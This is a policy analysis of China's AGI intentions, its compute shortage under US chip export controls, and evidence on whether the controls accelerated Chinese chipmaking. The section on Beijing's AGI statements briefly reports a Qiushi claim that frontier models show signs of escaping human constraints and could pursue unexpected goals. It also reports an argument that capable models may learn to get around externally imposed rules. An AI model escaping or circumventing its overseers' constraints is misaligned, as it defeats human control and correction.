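On the first two points, the evidence is hard to interpret because Beijing's import limits hide what Chinese companies would choose for themselves. Because of those limits, an American decision to sell more H200s would also have little effect for now unless Beijing let them in. Withholding chips has a practical advantage, since Washington can do it without China's consent, but nobody has yet shown that it wins American companies enough foreign customers to make up for the lost sales and the retaliation.

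## Whether China is racing toward AGI

The Chinese government's plans for AI are mostly about putting it into factories, schools and hospitals. The founder of DeepSeek says he cares more about AGI than about profit. People who cite the plans and people who cite the founder are often describing different actors, and a government and a company can want different things. Neither statement shows how much money or how many chips go toward AGI. For the chip controls, "racing" is best defined as giving up other things to reach AGI sooner, so spending matters at least as much as stated goals.

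### What Beijing has said about AGI

China's cabinet, the State Council, set out its main AI policy in August 2025 in *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative*. The plan, usually called "AI+", encourages nearly every industry and part of society to adopt AI by 2035. AI devices, agents and applications should reach 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030, according to Arcesati's *China’s next five-year bet on AI*, a commentary for the Berlin think tank MERICS. Arcesati thinks these targets are meant to show officials and companies where to put their effort, and are not binding quotas.

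The AI+ plan apparently doesn't mention AGI, but the Five-Year Plan of March 2026, which sets priorities until 2030, does. According to AI Safety in China's newsletter analysis *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), this is the term's first appearance in a major national document since a brief mention at a Politburo session in 2023. The short clause, as translated in Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*, states that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence".

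Translators disagree about what the planners meant to explore. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on the plan, Johanna Costigan translates the Chinese term, 通用人工智能, as "general-purpose AI". That describes a tool with many uses, whereas American definitions of AGI compare a machine with a human mind. A good chatbot might almost satisfy the clause as she translates it. But Chinese writers also use the term for AGI in the American sense. Fan Yaolin (范尧林, 2026), who works at a research centre under the industry ministry, put the English abbreviation beside it in a newspaper essay, *我们需要什么样的通用人工智能* ("What kind of AGI do we need?"). Fan argued that China should want AGI only if people can trace and constrain what it does.

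The verb "explore" is easier to interpret than the noun. Trivium suggests that Beijing either doubts that building ever larger models is the only route to AGI or doesn't want to tie national strategy to a disputed concept. The same planners demanded "decisive breakthroughs" and "extraordinary measures" on chips, so they use urgent language when they want to. Costigan also points out that the government's annual work report for 2026 doesn't mention AGI. Beijing seems to regard AGI as worth researching but not as an immediate task.

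In November 2026 the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published a much more alarming article, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"). In it, Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) wrote that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan also warned that during an "intelligence explosion" (usually a runaway process in which AI keeps building better AI), AI could develop goals that people did not expect and might even threaten human survival. The journal's website repeated the passage eleven days later in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (求是网, 2026), so its publication was probably not an editor's oversight.

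*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the online forum LessWrong, reports that Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language about existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. It adds that some Chinese readers understand the phrase more loosely, as an "intelligence burst", and that the article may express the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

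Qing Yuan uses the danger to argue for global rules and against unilateral export controls, without asking anyone to slow down. The article came out three days before Xi Jinping met Trump, when a warning about shared risks was diplomatically convenient. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the Party regards AI as just another industrial technology. *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), an essay by Yang Jianlei in another Party journal, 红旗文稿, had described AI in almost those terms in June. It called AI a "production tool" and urged China to give up the Western habit of piling up computing power. If China's leaders did come to expect an intelligence explosion, they might become more cautious or decide that China had to get there first.

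### What the companies want

The most detailed statement of a Chinese company's aims comes from a private meeting in May 2026, when Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, spoke to investors for about four hours. A record of the meeting spread online in July. DeepSeek has not confirmed the record, but EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (2026) reports that a Chinese newspaper, *National Business Daily*, obtained a copy and that an institution involved in the investment verified it.

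Liang told the investors that DeepSeek's one main line of work was AGI. In 凤凰网's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？* (2026), a collection of 52 of his remarks, he describes the route as a staircase. The step in 2025 was chain-of-thought, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers. In 2026 it was agents, which carry out tasks on their own. Next comes continual learning, the ability to keep learning on the job as an employee does. Liang expects this to lead to a "gradual singularity", in which AI can do everything people do, including developing better AI, and he puts robots last.

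This plan already affects what DeepSeek builds. Liang said the next model was meant first to help DeepSeek's own developers, because that was the fastest way to AGI. He prioritized coding agents over agents for finance or medicine, and declined to work on video generation because it was not on the main path to AGI.

If the record is genuine, Liang probably means what he says about AGI. A founder who is raising money has a motive to make big promises, but Liang also told the investors that DeepSeek would take only a "reasonable" profit and was a long way from putting business first, which are unusual things to say when seeking investment. The leak did not obviously help the company either. Stanciuc (2026), in *DeepSeek pauses fundraising after founder's leaked comments go viral*, reports that DeepSeek suspended its second funding round after posts spread about its reliance on Nvidia and how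 far China is behind the United States.

Other Chinese companies share DeepSeek's goal. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, whom Thompson also interviewed, says that Moonshot names AGI and globalisation as its aims. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only the beginning and that the eventual goal was a self-improving superintelligence.

Several companies are also interested in "recursive self-improvement", in which AI does the research needed to build better AI. According to jacquesthibs, Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Chow (2026) reports in *China races against US for AI's holy grail* that Luo Fuli, who leads the development of Xiaomi's AI model, predicted in March that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend of the coming year.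 Senior policymakers heard her say this at a state-backed technology forum.

Phrases like "self-training" can describe a model that writes its own practice exercises or one that designs its successor, so they are better evidence of what interests Chinese companies than of how much progress those companies have made. jacquesthibs has the impression that these companies take human-level AI seriously but not yet superintelligence, though Wu's speech is an exception.

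Some observers think Chinese researchers have a different kind of AGI in mind. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab writes that they expect human-level intelligence to require experience of the physical world, through robots, while Americans imagine a sudden explosion in software. That vision would suit China, which has many robot factories and too few chips. But Liang's staircase puts robots last, after coding agents and AI that does AI research, which is much closer to the American plan. If other Chinese laboratories agree with Liang, Americans who expect them to spend the next few years on robots could miss what they are doing.

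### Where the money and chips go

American companies are spending far more on AI than Chinese ones. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had announced $650 billion in AI spending for 2026, according to Kyle Chan's *China is running multiple AI races*, a Brookings commentary from early that year. Fortune's figures from October add up to as much as $740 billion. Alibaba promised in February 2025 to spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud computing and AI over three years, and later said it would spend more. The *Financial Times* reported in December 2025 that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, planned to spend about $23 billion in 2026. By Chan's figure, the four American companies planned to spend an average of about $160 billion each in 2026, around seven times ByteDance's figure and nine times Alibaba's original yearly average.

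These numbers are a poor measure of what Chinese companies want, although they would look very different if China were trying to outspend the United States on the way to AGI. Chinese companies have less money than American ones, and American controls limit which chips they can buy. Much of the American spending also pays for ordinary cloud services. The share of its chips that each company uses for research on new models, rather than for serving customers, would be more revealing, but companies rarely publish it.

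A company can be wholly devoted to AGI and still have very little compute for it by American standards. 凤凰网's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), a digest of the leaked record, puts DeepSeek's computing power at the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips. Liang said this put DeepSeek 12 to 18 months behind the United States, and that it was trying to catch up using one-twentieth of the compute.

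The Chinese state's spending shows little sign of a race. In the DigiChina collection, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society describes plans for the government to buy computing services and make compute cheaper for small and medium-sized companies. Ben Murphy of CSET notes that leading companies will get more freedom to choose their technical approaches in state-funded projects. Both policies spread resources and decisions among many companies, whereas a crash programme would concentrate them.

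Beijing wants to pool computing power, but not in the way a crash programme would. According to Kendra Schaefer of Trivium, a planned national network will send work to data centres with idle chips. This is useful for thousands of separate jobs, such as a hospital's image analysis or a factory's quality checks. It is less suited to training one very large model, because the chips have to exchange results constantly and work best close together. Triolo mentions that the government will also "explore" ultra-large computing clusters. Such a cluster could train a leading model, but it could also serve ordinary customers.

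The strongest evidence against a state-led race is that Beijing left some 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong. That is thirty times as many chips as Liang said DeepSeek had, and the H200 is better than older H-series chips. A government desperate to reach AGI within a year or two would be unlikely to leave them there. But it might if it expected a longer contest and wanted Chinese chipmakers to be ready for it, so the decision is better evidence of Beijing's sense of urgency than of its final goal.

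### How specialists read the evidence

Chan thinks that Chinese companies are mostly racing to make AI cheaper, get more people to use it and build it into physical products, rather than to reach AGI. Plenty of evidence supports this view. Chinese engineers have learned to store a model's numbers in 4 bits instead of 16, which cuts the memory they take up by about three-quarters and may let some models run on a personal device. Developers have downloaded Chinese models more often than American ones on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Chinese companies also sell phones whose AI assistants can order food, and they run driverless taxis in many cities. All of this fits what Beijing asks for and what companies can do with few chips.

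Making AI cheaper is not really an alternative to pursuing AGI, though, because the engineering that puts a model on a phone can also bring a small laboratory closer to the frontier. Liang told the investors that efficient computing lets DeepSeek train a larger model on the same chips. In 凤凰网's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议内容曝光* (2026), he says that he believes in scale and that DeepSeek's models aren't larger only because it lacks the compute.

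Sheehan's account is mainly about China's leaders. He says in Thompson's interviews that Xi expects AI to improve a huge number of industries, and that it is "far and away" the technology China's leaders care most about. He thinks Chinese leaders, unlike Americans, judge new evidence without having already decided that AGI is coming. This would explain why Beijing put a single cautious clause about AGI in a long plan and then published a warning about an intelligence explosion eight months later. It also implies that the leaders could change their minds if the evidence changed.

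Some Chinese scholars describe their country's approach in similar terms. In *China’s AI Strategy*, Di contrasts a pragmatic focus on applications with speculative attempts to reach AGI. Huang Ping, the subject of Sinification's *China’s AI Path and the Needham Question*, expects China to do better at developing what others have invented (going "from 1 to 10") than at inventing (going from 0 to 1).

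Chorzempa calls himself an outlier for believing that Chinese companies take AGI and recursive self-improvement more seriously than most people think. The statements from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and Alibaba have made his position easier to defend. When Chan wrote, Liang and Wu could be seen as exceptions, but by the end of 2026 too many of China's leading developers had made similar statements for that description to fit well.

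Sheehan and Chorzempa can both be right, because Sheehan describes the leadership and Chorzempa the companies. A government can want AI in every factory while some of the country's best laboratories work toward AGI, and it can tolerate this as long as their models are useful in the meantime. So it is misleading to say either that China as a whole is racing toward AGI or that it has no interest in AGI.

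### How a follower could reach AGI soon after the leader

Chorzempa also says that Chinese laboratories think of themselves as "fast followers". A fast follower lets someone else discover what works, then copies it quickly and cheaply. China could reach AGI this way without appearing to race toward it.

Following is cheaper than leading because the leader pays for experiments that fail, while the follower can often guess from a finished product which approach succeeded. Published research and departing employees provide further clues, and distillation lets the follower learn directly from the leader's model. Chinese laboratories also hope to save money on safety. Chorzempa says they see American companies struggling with alignment, the problem of making AI do what people intend, and expect to reuse the solutions. But Fan argues that people cannot reliably add safety to a finished system,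 because a capable model may learn to get around rules imposed from outside.

Even a follower that copies nothing directly may not be far behind. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by two-thirds every year, and a Chinese laboratory's compute triples every year. Together, these would have the same effect as increasing compute ninefold each year. A laboratory that began with one-twentieth of the leader's compute could then match what the leader can do today in about 16 months, though the leader would have advanced further by then. These growth rates are illustrative, but the result falls within Liang's estimate of 12 to 18 months. Liang hopes to shorten the delay to six months or even three.

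The strategy depends on having models to imitate, and Chinese laboratories would have much less to work from if American companies stopped releasing their best ones. They might also fall further behind if AI began to do most AI research and this let the companies with the most chips advance faster.

The AGI-race argument requires only that China be able to follow the United States to AGI, so American officials can't take much comfort from China's modest spending and cautious plans. If a Chinese laboratory built AGI a year after an American one, how much that lead mattered would depend on what the United States could do in that year.

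### How sure one can be, and what would reveal a change

Beijing's public policy until 2030 fairly clearly puts applications first, since the AI+ plan, the Five-Year Plan and state spending all favour them. The evidence is almost as strong that DeepSeek wants AGI and that several of its competitors at least say they do. There is much less evidence about what Xi and his closest colleagues privately expect from AI, or whether they would help a laboratory that seemed close to AGI. A secret programme is possible, though it would be hard to hide if it needed hundreds of thousands of chips and the engineers to run them. Some defence planners don't rely on judgements about a rival's intentions and prepare instead for what it could do.

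The clearest sign of a state-led race would be an order to pool chips for one purpose. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance all use their chips to earn money, so if the government made them hand over a large share to a single laboratory, it would be accepting commercial losses for a better model. It would be almost as strong a sign if Beijing let in the H200s from Hong Kong and sent most of them to one training cluster.

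Other developments would be more ambiguous. New data centres and larger chip subsidies would help China race toward AGI, but it also needs them to spread AI through its economy. If DeepSeek stopped publishing its models, it might be protecting a breakthrough or trying to make more money. More talk of AGI from company founders would add little evidence, since they already talk about it.

A change in official wording would be weaker evidence than a transfer of chips, but it might come earlier. The government publishes a work report each March with its tasks for the year. If the 2027 report included a specific AGI task for ministries with a deadline, that would clearly depart from a plan that only calls for exploration.

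## What scarce chips do to a country that wants to apply AI

Beijing's target of 90% penetration for AI devices, agents and applications by 2030 would require a lot of inference, but some uses need far more than others. A simple chatbot writes a few hundred words in reply to a question. A reasoning model may write several pages of working before it answers, and an agent can work for hours, reading files, trying things and checking the results. A robot that relies on a large model to choose its next action has to keep running that model all day, even when nobody is talking to it.

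### How many chips a national service would need

*US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) cites an estimate by the China Internet Network Information Center that over 700 million Chinese had tried generative AI by mid-2026. Models read and write text in tokens, fragments about the length of a short word. If 300 million of those people use a chatbot on a given day, and each receives ten answers of 500 tokens, the service would have to produce roughly 1.5 trillion tokens that day.

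Each token takes about two operations for each model parameter in use. With 40 billion parameters in use, the day's work takes 1.2 × 10²³ operations. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, reports that a Huawei system of 384 Ascend 910C chips does 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, or about 780 trillion per chip. A chip that is writing text spends much of its time waiting for data from memory, so this estimate assumes it runs at a tenth of that speed. About 18,000 chips could then do the work if questions arrived evenly throughout the day. Doubling the capacity to handle busy hours would take about 36,000.

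That is not many for a country of China's size. But if the model reasons at length and writes ten times as much for each answer, the service needs 360,000 chips. If 50 million office workers also have agents that each write 300,000 tokens a day, the agents need another 360,000. The total of 720,000 is more than the roughly 650,000 910Cs that ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates Chinese buyers have acquired. A well-tuned service might get two or three times as much output from each chip, but going from simple chat to reasoning and agents still multiplies the number of chips needed by 20 in this example, however fast the chips are.

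### How much compute China has

The research group Epoch AI used customs records to estimate that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* put the capacity of China's largest AI data centre, Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, at 7% of that of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

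Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the Chinese site has as much compute as 81,000 Nvidia H100s, and projects that it will have as much as 141,000 H100s by early 2028. Its current compute is equivalent to about 105,000 of Huawei's 910Cs. On the assumptions above, Horinger has nearly three times the compute needed to run the simple chat service for 300 million people, but less than a third of what the reasoning version would need.

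ChinaTalk tried to count all the chips that Chinese companies can use, wherever they are. It measured them in H100-equivalents, so a chip with half an H100's computing speed counts as half.

| Source of compute | Median estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
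| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.35 million |

The total is about 2.8 million, or roughly an eighth of the world's compute. A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on the compute Chinese models need for training and use, is nearly the same. Without the rented chips, China has about 9% of the world total, close to Epoch AI's estimate. The ranges are wide, though, and nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much Chinese customers rent.

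For a country that mainly wants to apply AI, counting chips by computing speed makes the gap look too large. ChinaTalk's total counts about 1.5 million Nvidia H20s as only 224,000 H100s on this basis, though ChinaTalk describes the H20 as arguably better than the H100 for serving users. Counting each H20 as one H100 would raise China's total from 2.8 million to about 4 million.

### How far behind Chinese models are

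The gap between models looks much smaller than the gap in compute, at least in test scores. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate that the gap was 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. By October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%. The website *US vs China* cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index for a gap of 2.7 percentage points, down from at least 17.5 in early 2023.

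Estimates of the lag in months look worse for China. Chan (2026) told a House committee in April that the best Chinese models trailed American ones by "several months or more". In May, Liang Wenfeng estimated that his own company, DeepSeek, was 12 to 18 months behind. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November that the lag could reach nine months.

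These figures don't necessarily contradict each other. Suppose an American model gets 97% of a test's steps right and a Chinese model gets 94%. The Chinese model makes twice as many mistakes. On a 20-step job where every step has to be right, the American model would succeed 54% of the time and the Chinese model 29%. A small gap on short questions can therefore be a large one for agents, and closing it might take many months of work.

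Estimates of the gap between Chinese and American AI also depend on which models are compared. Public rankings leave out unreleased models, such as Claude Mythos Preview when only Anthropic's partners had it. Liang was comparing DeepSeek with the United States, while Bloomberg Intelligence uses whichever Chinese model does best. Developers can also train models for the skills that popular tests measure, which narrows the gap in scores more than the gap in general usefulness.

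Even if Chinese and American models were equally good, the country with more chips could use them more. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, but argued that America's larger stock of chips would matter more for transforming the economy. For example, two hospitals might have equally good software, but only one might have enough computing power to run it for every patient.

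### Signs of a shortage

Some Chinese companies have had to turn customers away. An Asia Society commentary in favour of tighter controls reports that after releasing its GLM-4.7 model in December, Zhipu (Z.ai) limited daily sign-ups for its coding service to 20% of their earlier number because demand had overwhelmed its servers. DeepSeek often reports degraded service. After releasing its R1 model in early 2025, it restricted other companies' access, presumably because it had too few chips, according to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025).

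Developers mostly blame the chip shortage. Liang said in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem was the bans on advanced chips, never money. Wang Qi, a senior executive at Tencent's cloud business, suggested in 2025 that a lack of chips could slow AI adoption by limiting inference or making it more expensive. A company short of chips may exaggerate the problem to get subsidies or excuse a weak product, but rationing service to paying customers costs it money, so rationing is stronger evidence of a shortage than executives' statements.

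The newest evidence comes from The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), which reports that Zhipu has delayed GLM-5.5, originally planned for November, partly because American companies have improved their defences against distillation. The new American rule on foreign data centres could push the release into 2027. In the worst case, where Moonshot loses all its overseas computing, it expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more. All of this comes from unnamed sources.

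Rental prices outside China have so far fallen instead. An hour on an Nvidia B300 cost $7.72 at the end of October and $7.19 some weeks later, according to The Business Times. Meanwhile, Asian data centres were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. Prices would be expected to fall if the rule had pushed Chinese companies out of that market, but a few weeks of one price index can't establish the cause.

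American controls are only one cause of the shortage. *Z.ai's next growth engine starts where compute scarcity ends* (Li, 2026) reports that Zhipu raised its target for annual recurring revenue by 25%, to $3 billion, after new financing eased its computing bottleneck. Zhipu's bottleneck was therefore partly a lack of money. Beijing's own import limits also contribute to the shortage. The 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong would add about a third to the compute that ChinaTalk thinks is physically in China.

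China has also used its chips badly. AI Frontiers cites media reports that up to 80% of them may have been idle in 2025. Many belonged to medium-sized data centres that state-owned companies had managed poorly and that were too unreliable to serve models to many users. China can therefore have idle chips and overloaded services at the same time, and better management could relieve some of the shortage without more imports.

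### What softens the shortage

Efficient design does the most to stretch Chinese companies' supply of chips. Chan says they rely heavily on "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, and on methods that reduce the work of processing long texts. Zhipu says that GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, matches models with two to three trillion. If that holds up in use, the company has cut the memory needed for that level of performance by well over half. American companies can also copy published methods, so efficiency is more certain to help China apply AI than to help it catch up.

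Chinese developers can also rely on foreign companies to supply the chips that run their models. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, Feldgoise, and Dohmen, 2026) counts at least 16 companies outside China, including Amazon, that offer DeepSeek's latest model. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American companies already widely use Chinese open-weight models. But this foreign supply does not help users in China, such as a hospital in Chengdu.

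Renting is the largest source of China's compute in ChinaTalk's estimate, at more than a third of the total. The rented chips are often newer than those in China, and they have mattered for training as well as serving users. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report that Nvidia chips abroad were crucial to developing Moonshot's Kimi K3. Renting is also the source most exposed to the November 2026 rule. If American officials enforced the rule fully and Chinese companies found no replacement, China would lose over a third of its compute within months.

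Smuggling provides perhaps half as much compute as renting. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled through 2025, with a median of 660,000, about 50% higher than ChinaTalk's median. Either median would be a large share of the compute in China. Smuggling on this scale makes the controls nearly irrelevant for small users. It is less useful to a company that wants one very large training cluster, because the chips arrive in scattered lots and Nvidia won't repair them.

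Distillation saves compute in another way, since a developer can pay once for an American model's answer to a hard question and then reuse it. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a university project that used about 5,000 answers from an OpenAI model to help train an Alibaba model. One US official considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason for China's progress, but two people familiar with Chinese developers call it one factor among several.

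The delay to GLM-5.5 suggests that distillation matters a good deal, but Chinese developers still have other models to distill. According to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026), Moonshot turned to those companies' models after OpenAI and Anthropic cut off its access. Distillation also can't reproduce everything a leading model can do, and developers still need chips to train and run the distilled model.

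### Which uses suffer most

A chip shortage most directly affects the training of the most capable models, which needs many fast chips in one place. The reported delays are in this work. Huawei's chips have been a poor substitute so far. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of them in Inner Mongolia, for inference only. Training on domestic chips is still possible, however. The food-delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Cunningham's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is plausible. If Beijing only wanted to spread the use of AI, it could tolerate a six-month delay at the frontier, because most businesses take longer than that to adopt a model they already have.

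Simple chat takes few chips, as the calculation above shows, so the shortage has not kept hundreds of millions of people from using AI for everyday questions. It is likely to do more harm to reasoning and agent services, which companies may have to ration or price too high for ordinary users. Analysts quoted by Tao say that Huawei's and Cambricon's processors can already handle many inference tasks, and that a long halt to H200 shipments would speed up the move to them.

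A chip shortage affects factories and robots least. Suppose a camera on a production line photographs ten parts a second, and a small image model needs 10 billion operations to check each picture for faults. One 910C running at a tenth of its rated speed could serve nearly 800 such cameras, so a million cameras would need about 1,300 chips. In practice, many factories would put a cheap chip beside each camera instead. Robots and cars also carry their own processors, partly because a distant data centre would take too long to respond.

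Government policy favours this kind of AI. In January 2026 eight Chinese agencies published a plan for AI in manufacturing that encourages distillation, which can put selected skills of a large model into one small enough for a factory. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates China as dominant in connected devices, and the G7 countries and their partners as dominant in chips and cloud computing. Manufacturing is the sector Beijing most wants to transform, and for now it needs scarce chips less than any other. Robots could need more of them if they come to depend on large general models, which someone would first have to train.

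Chinese companies have built few data centres abroad with Chinese chips. AI Frontiers found only one announced deal, for 3,000 Huawei chips in Malaysia, and the Malaysian government later withdrew the announcement. Chinese models have still spread abroad because others run them, but much of the money goes elsewhere. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Low prices and weaker products explain some of the gap, so the controls can't account for all of it.

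### Controls on chips and on chipmaking equipment

Chip controls make heavy AI use in China more expensive and slower to spread. They do little to stop light use, and almost nothing to stop a factory from inspecting its products with AI. Their effect will probably grow if AI agents become common, because demand for computing power would then rise much faster than efficient design can reduce it.

How much the controls limit China also depends on which chips Washington allows. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimates that Nvidia's H200 is nearly equal to its newer Blackwell chips for many kinds of inference, though Blackwells are up to five times as good at the inference that suits them best. Banning Blackwells but permitting H200s is therefore much less effective against a China focused on applying AI. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China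 more AI compute than it could make itself until at least 2028. The January 2026 rule would have relieved most of the shortage if Beijing had not refused to admit H200s in large numbers.

That refusal makes the controls on chipmaking equipment more important. If China won't buy many American chips, its new domestic compute is limited to what its own factories produce and what smugglers bring in. Chan identifies those factories as the main near-term bottleneck, because they lack the best lithography machines and have to make advanced chips with older ones, which produces many defective chips and makes the working ones more expensive. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

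Efficient models and distillation can reduce the number of chips a service needs, but they don't increase the number a factory can make. The equipment controls therefore limit the same heavy uses as the chip controls, even when Beijing prefers to buy domestic chips. They barely affect the simpler processors in cameras, cars and machine tools, which Chinese factories can make with the equipment they have. Tao quotes a telecom analyst who says that China has been expanding its capacity for these mainstream chips but still can't get the most advanced lithography machines.

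## Whether the controls sped up China's drive for its own chips

Both sides of the debate accept that Beijing wanted China to make its own chips long before October 2022. Critics of the controls claim that China has more of its own chips, or will have them sooner, than it would have if the United States had kept selling. The growth of Chinese chipmakers alone can't prove this, because they were already growing. The controls could also help Huawei find customers for its AI chips while making those chips harder to manufacture.

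### How a ban on Nvidia's chips can help Huawei

A new chipmaker needs customers before its chips are good, but companies that can buy from Nvidia have little reason to buy worse chips. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* describes how the Chinese government pressed companies for decades to buy Chinese chips, with disappointing results. The controls gave those companies a reason of their own to switch, because the US government could now cut off their supplies.

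Chinese toolmakers had 10–15% of China's chipmaking equipment market before the controls tightened. According to CSIS, their share reached 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025, exceeding Beijing's 30% target. TrendForce, a market research firm, expected Chinese suppliers to take half of the country's AI chip market in 2026. At least nine Chinese companies have shipped or taken orders for more than 10,000 AI chips.

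Companies are also cooperating more. In February 2025, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi Jinping that he was leading a network of over 2,000 companies. The network aimed to make China more than 70% self-sufficient across the whole chip supply chain by 2028. Martijn Rasser, a technology analyst interviewed by The Cipher Brief, thinks that date is possible for older chips but not for the advanced ones that AI needs.

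CSIS estimates that the state has also spent about $150 billion on chips since 2014. In the Five-Year Plan of March 2026, the government promises "extraordinary measures" to reduce dependence on foreign technology but doesn't define them. Trivium China found a possible explanation in an article that the Central Party School's journal published alongside the plan, which cites the subsidies and local-production requirements in American and European chip laws as examples of such measures. The government also named chips a "pillar industry", which usually brings cheap credit and public contracts. But none of the planning documents explicitly calls for massive new subsidies or for replacing all foreign chips.

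### What China was doing before the controls

Most of these policies are older than the controls. FDD's *Why Export Controls Work* (2025) points to the national chip investment fund of 2014 and to Made in China 2025, the industrial plan of 2015. A technical roadmap for that plan set a 2030 deadline for China to build the most advanced kind of lithography machine. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* shows that an official plan called for self-sufficiency in chips as early as 2006.

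China has also succeeded in industries where the United States imposed no controls. It came to dominate solar cells and the machines that make them, and Tesla's factory in Shanghai helped train the suppliers that now serve Tesla's Chinese competitors. So even if China's chip industry has grown faster since the controls began, it might have grown just as fast without them.

CSIS examined research spending at the eight largest listed Chinese chip toolmakers. Spending rose extremely quickly from 2015 to 2021, then kept rising more slowly. If the October 2022 rules had set off a boom, growth should have sped up. It may have slowed because the rules cut the toolmakers off from American parts and expertise, or because Chinese factories were stockpiling foreign machines. The data exclude Huawei's equipment subsidiaries, which publish no accounts and may be spending a great deal.

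The rise in Chinese toolmakers' market share is better evidence for the critics, although most of it came late. CSIS puts the share at only 9.6% in 2023, a year after the controls began, while another estimate puts it at 15%. The later gains probably came mainly from factories making older kinds of chips. Chinese factories also kept buying abroad. Five big foreign toolmakers sold them $38 billion of products and services in 2024, 66% more than in 2022 (Caixin Global's *US House panel urges tighter curbs on chip equipment exports to China* (2025)).

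American restrictions did make Beijing more determined to develop its own chips, but the most important one came four years before the export controls of October 2022. In April 2018 the United States cut off ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company, from American chips. CSIS's *China’s New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War* calls this the decisive moment for China's chip strategy. The memory maker YMTC started removing American technology from its factories in 2019, before any significant American controls applied to it, and had more than 800 people working on the project full time. By October 2022 Chinese companies already feared being cut off, so selling them AI chips after that would not have restored their trust.

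### What economists have measured

No study has yet isolated the effect of the October 2022 chip rules. Economists have instead studied the Entity List and an older rule, and the differences between their results help explain who gains and who loses from a control.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, studied a 2007 American rule on goods with possible military uses. BIS had planned to restrict 77 categories but dropped 18 of them after a review. The researchers compared Chinese companies that had imported the restricted goods with companies that had imported only the dropped ones. After the rule, research spending rose 49% and patent applications rose 41% in the first group relative to the second. Among Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods, patent applications in related technologies more than quadrupled.

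This is the strongest statistical evidence that controls stimulate innovation, but it doesn't show that China replaced what it had lost. Companies' imports of the restricted goods from all countries fell by 55%, and a patent application doesn't guarantee a working product. The two groups also differed from the start, because BIS had kept the goods with the most military value. Some of the extra research may have come from large state programmes in strategic technologies, which Beijing had launched the year before.

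*Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank paper by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), found almost the opposite for companies on the Entity List. It compared Chinese companies on the list with others that had similar patent records. Being put on the list reduced a company's patent applications by 9.9%, or by 14% after adjusting for patent quality. The whole decline came from companies that had previously worked with American inventors. However, Chinese patenting rose modestly in the fields that supply technology to the sanctioned fields.

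The two papers agree that when a control takes away an American product, Chinese companies that could make a substitute gain a market and do more research. Companies that needed the product may innovate more or less, depending partly on how much they had learned from Americans. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) finds that American patent applications in China fell by 12% to 40% in restricted fields compared with others, which suggests that learning from Americans has become harder.

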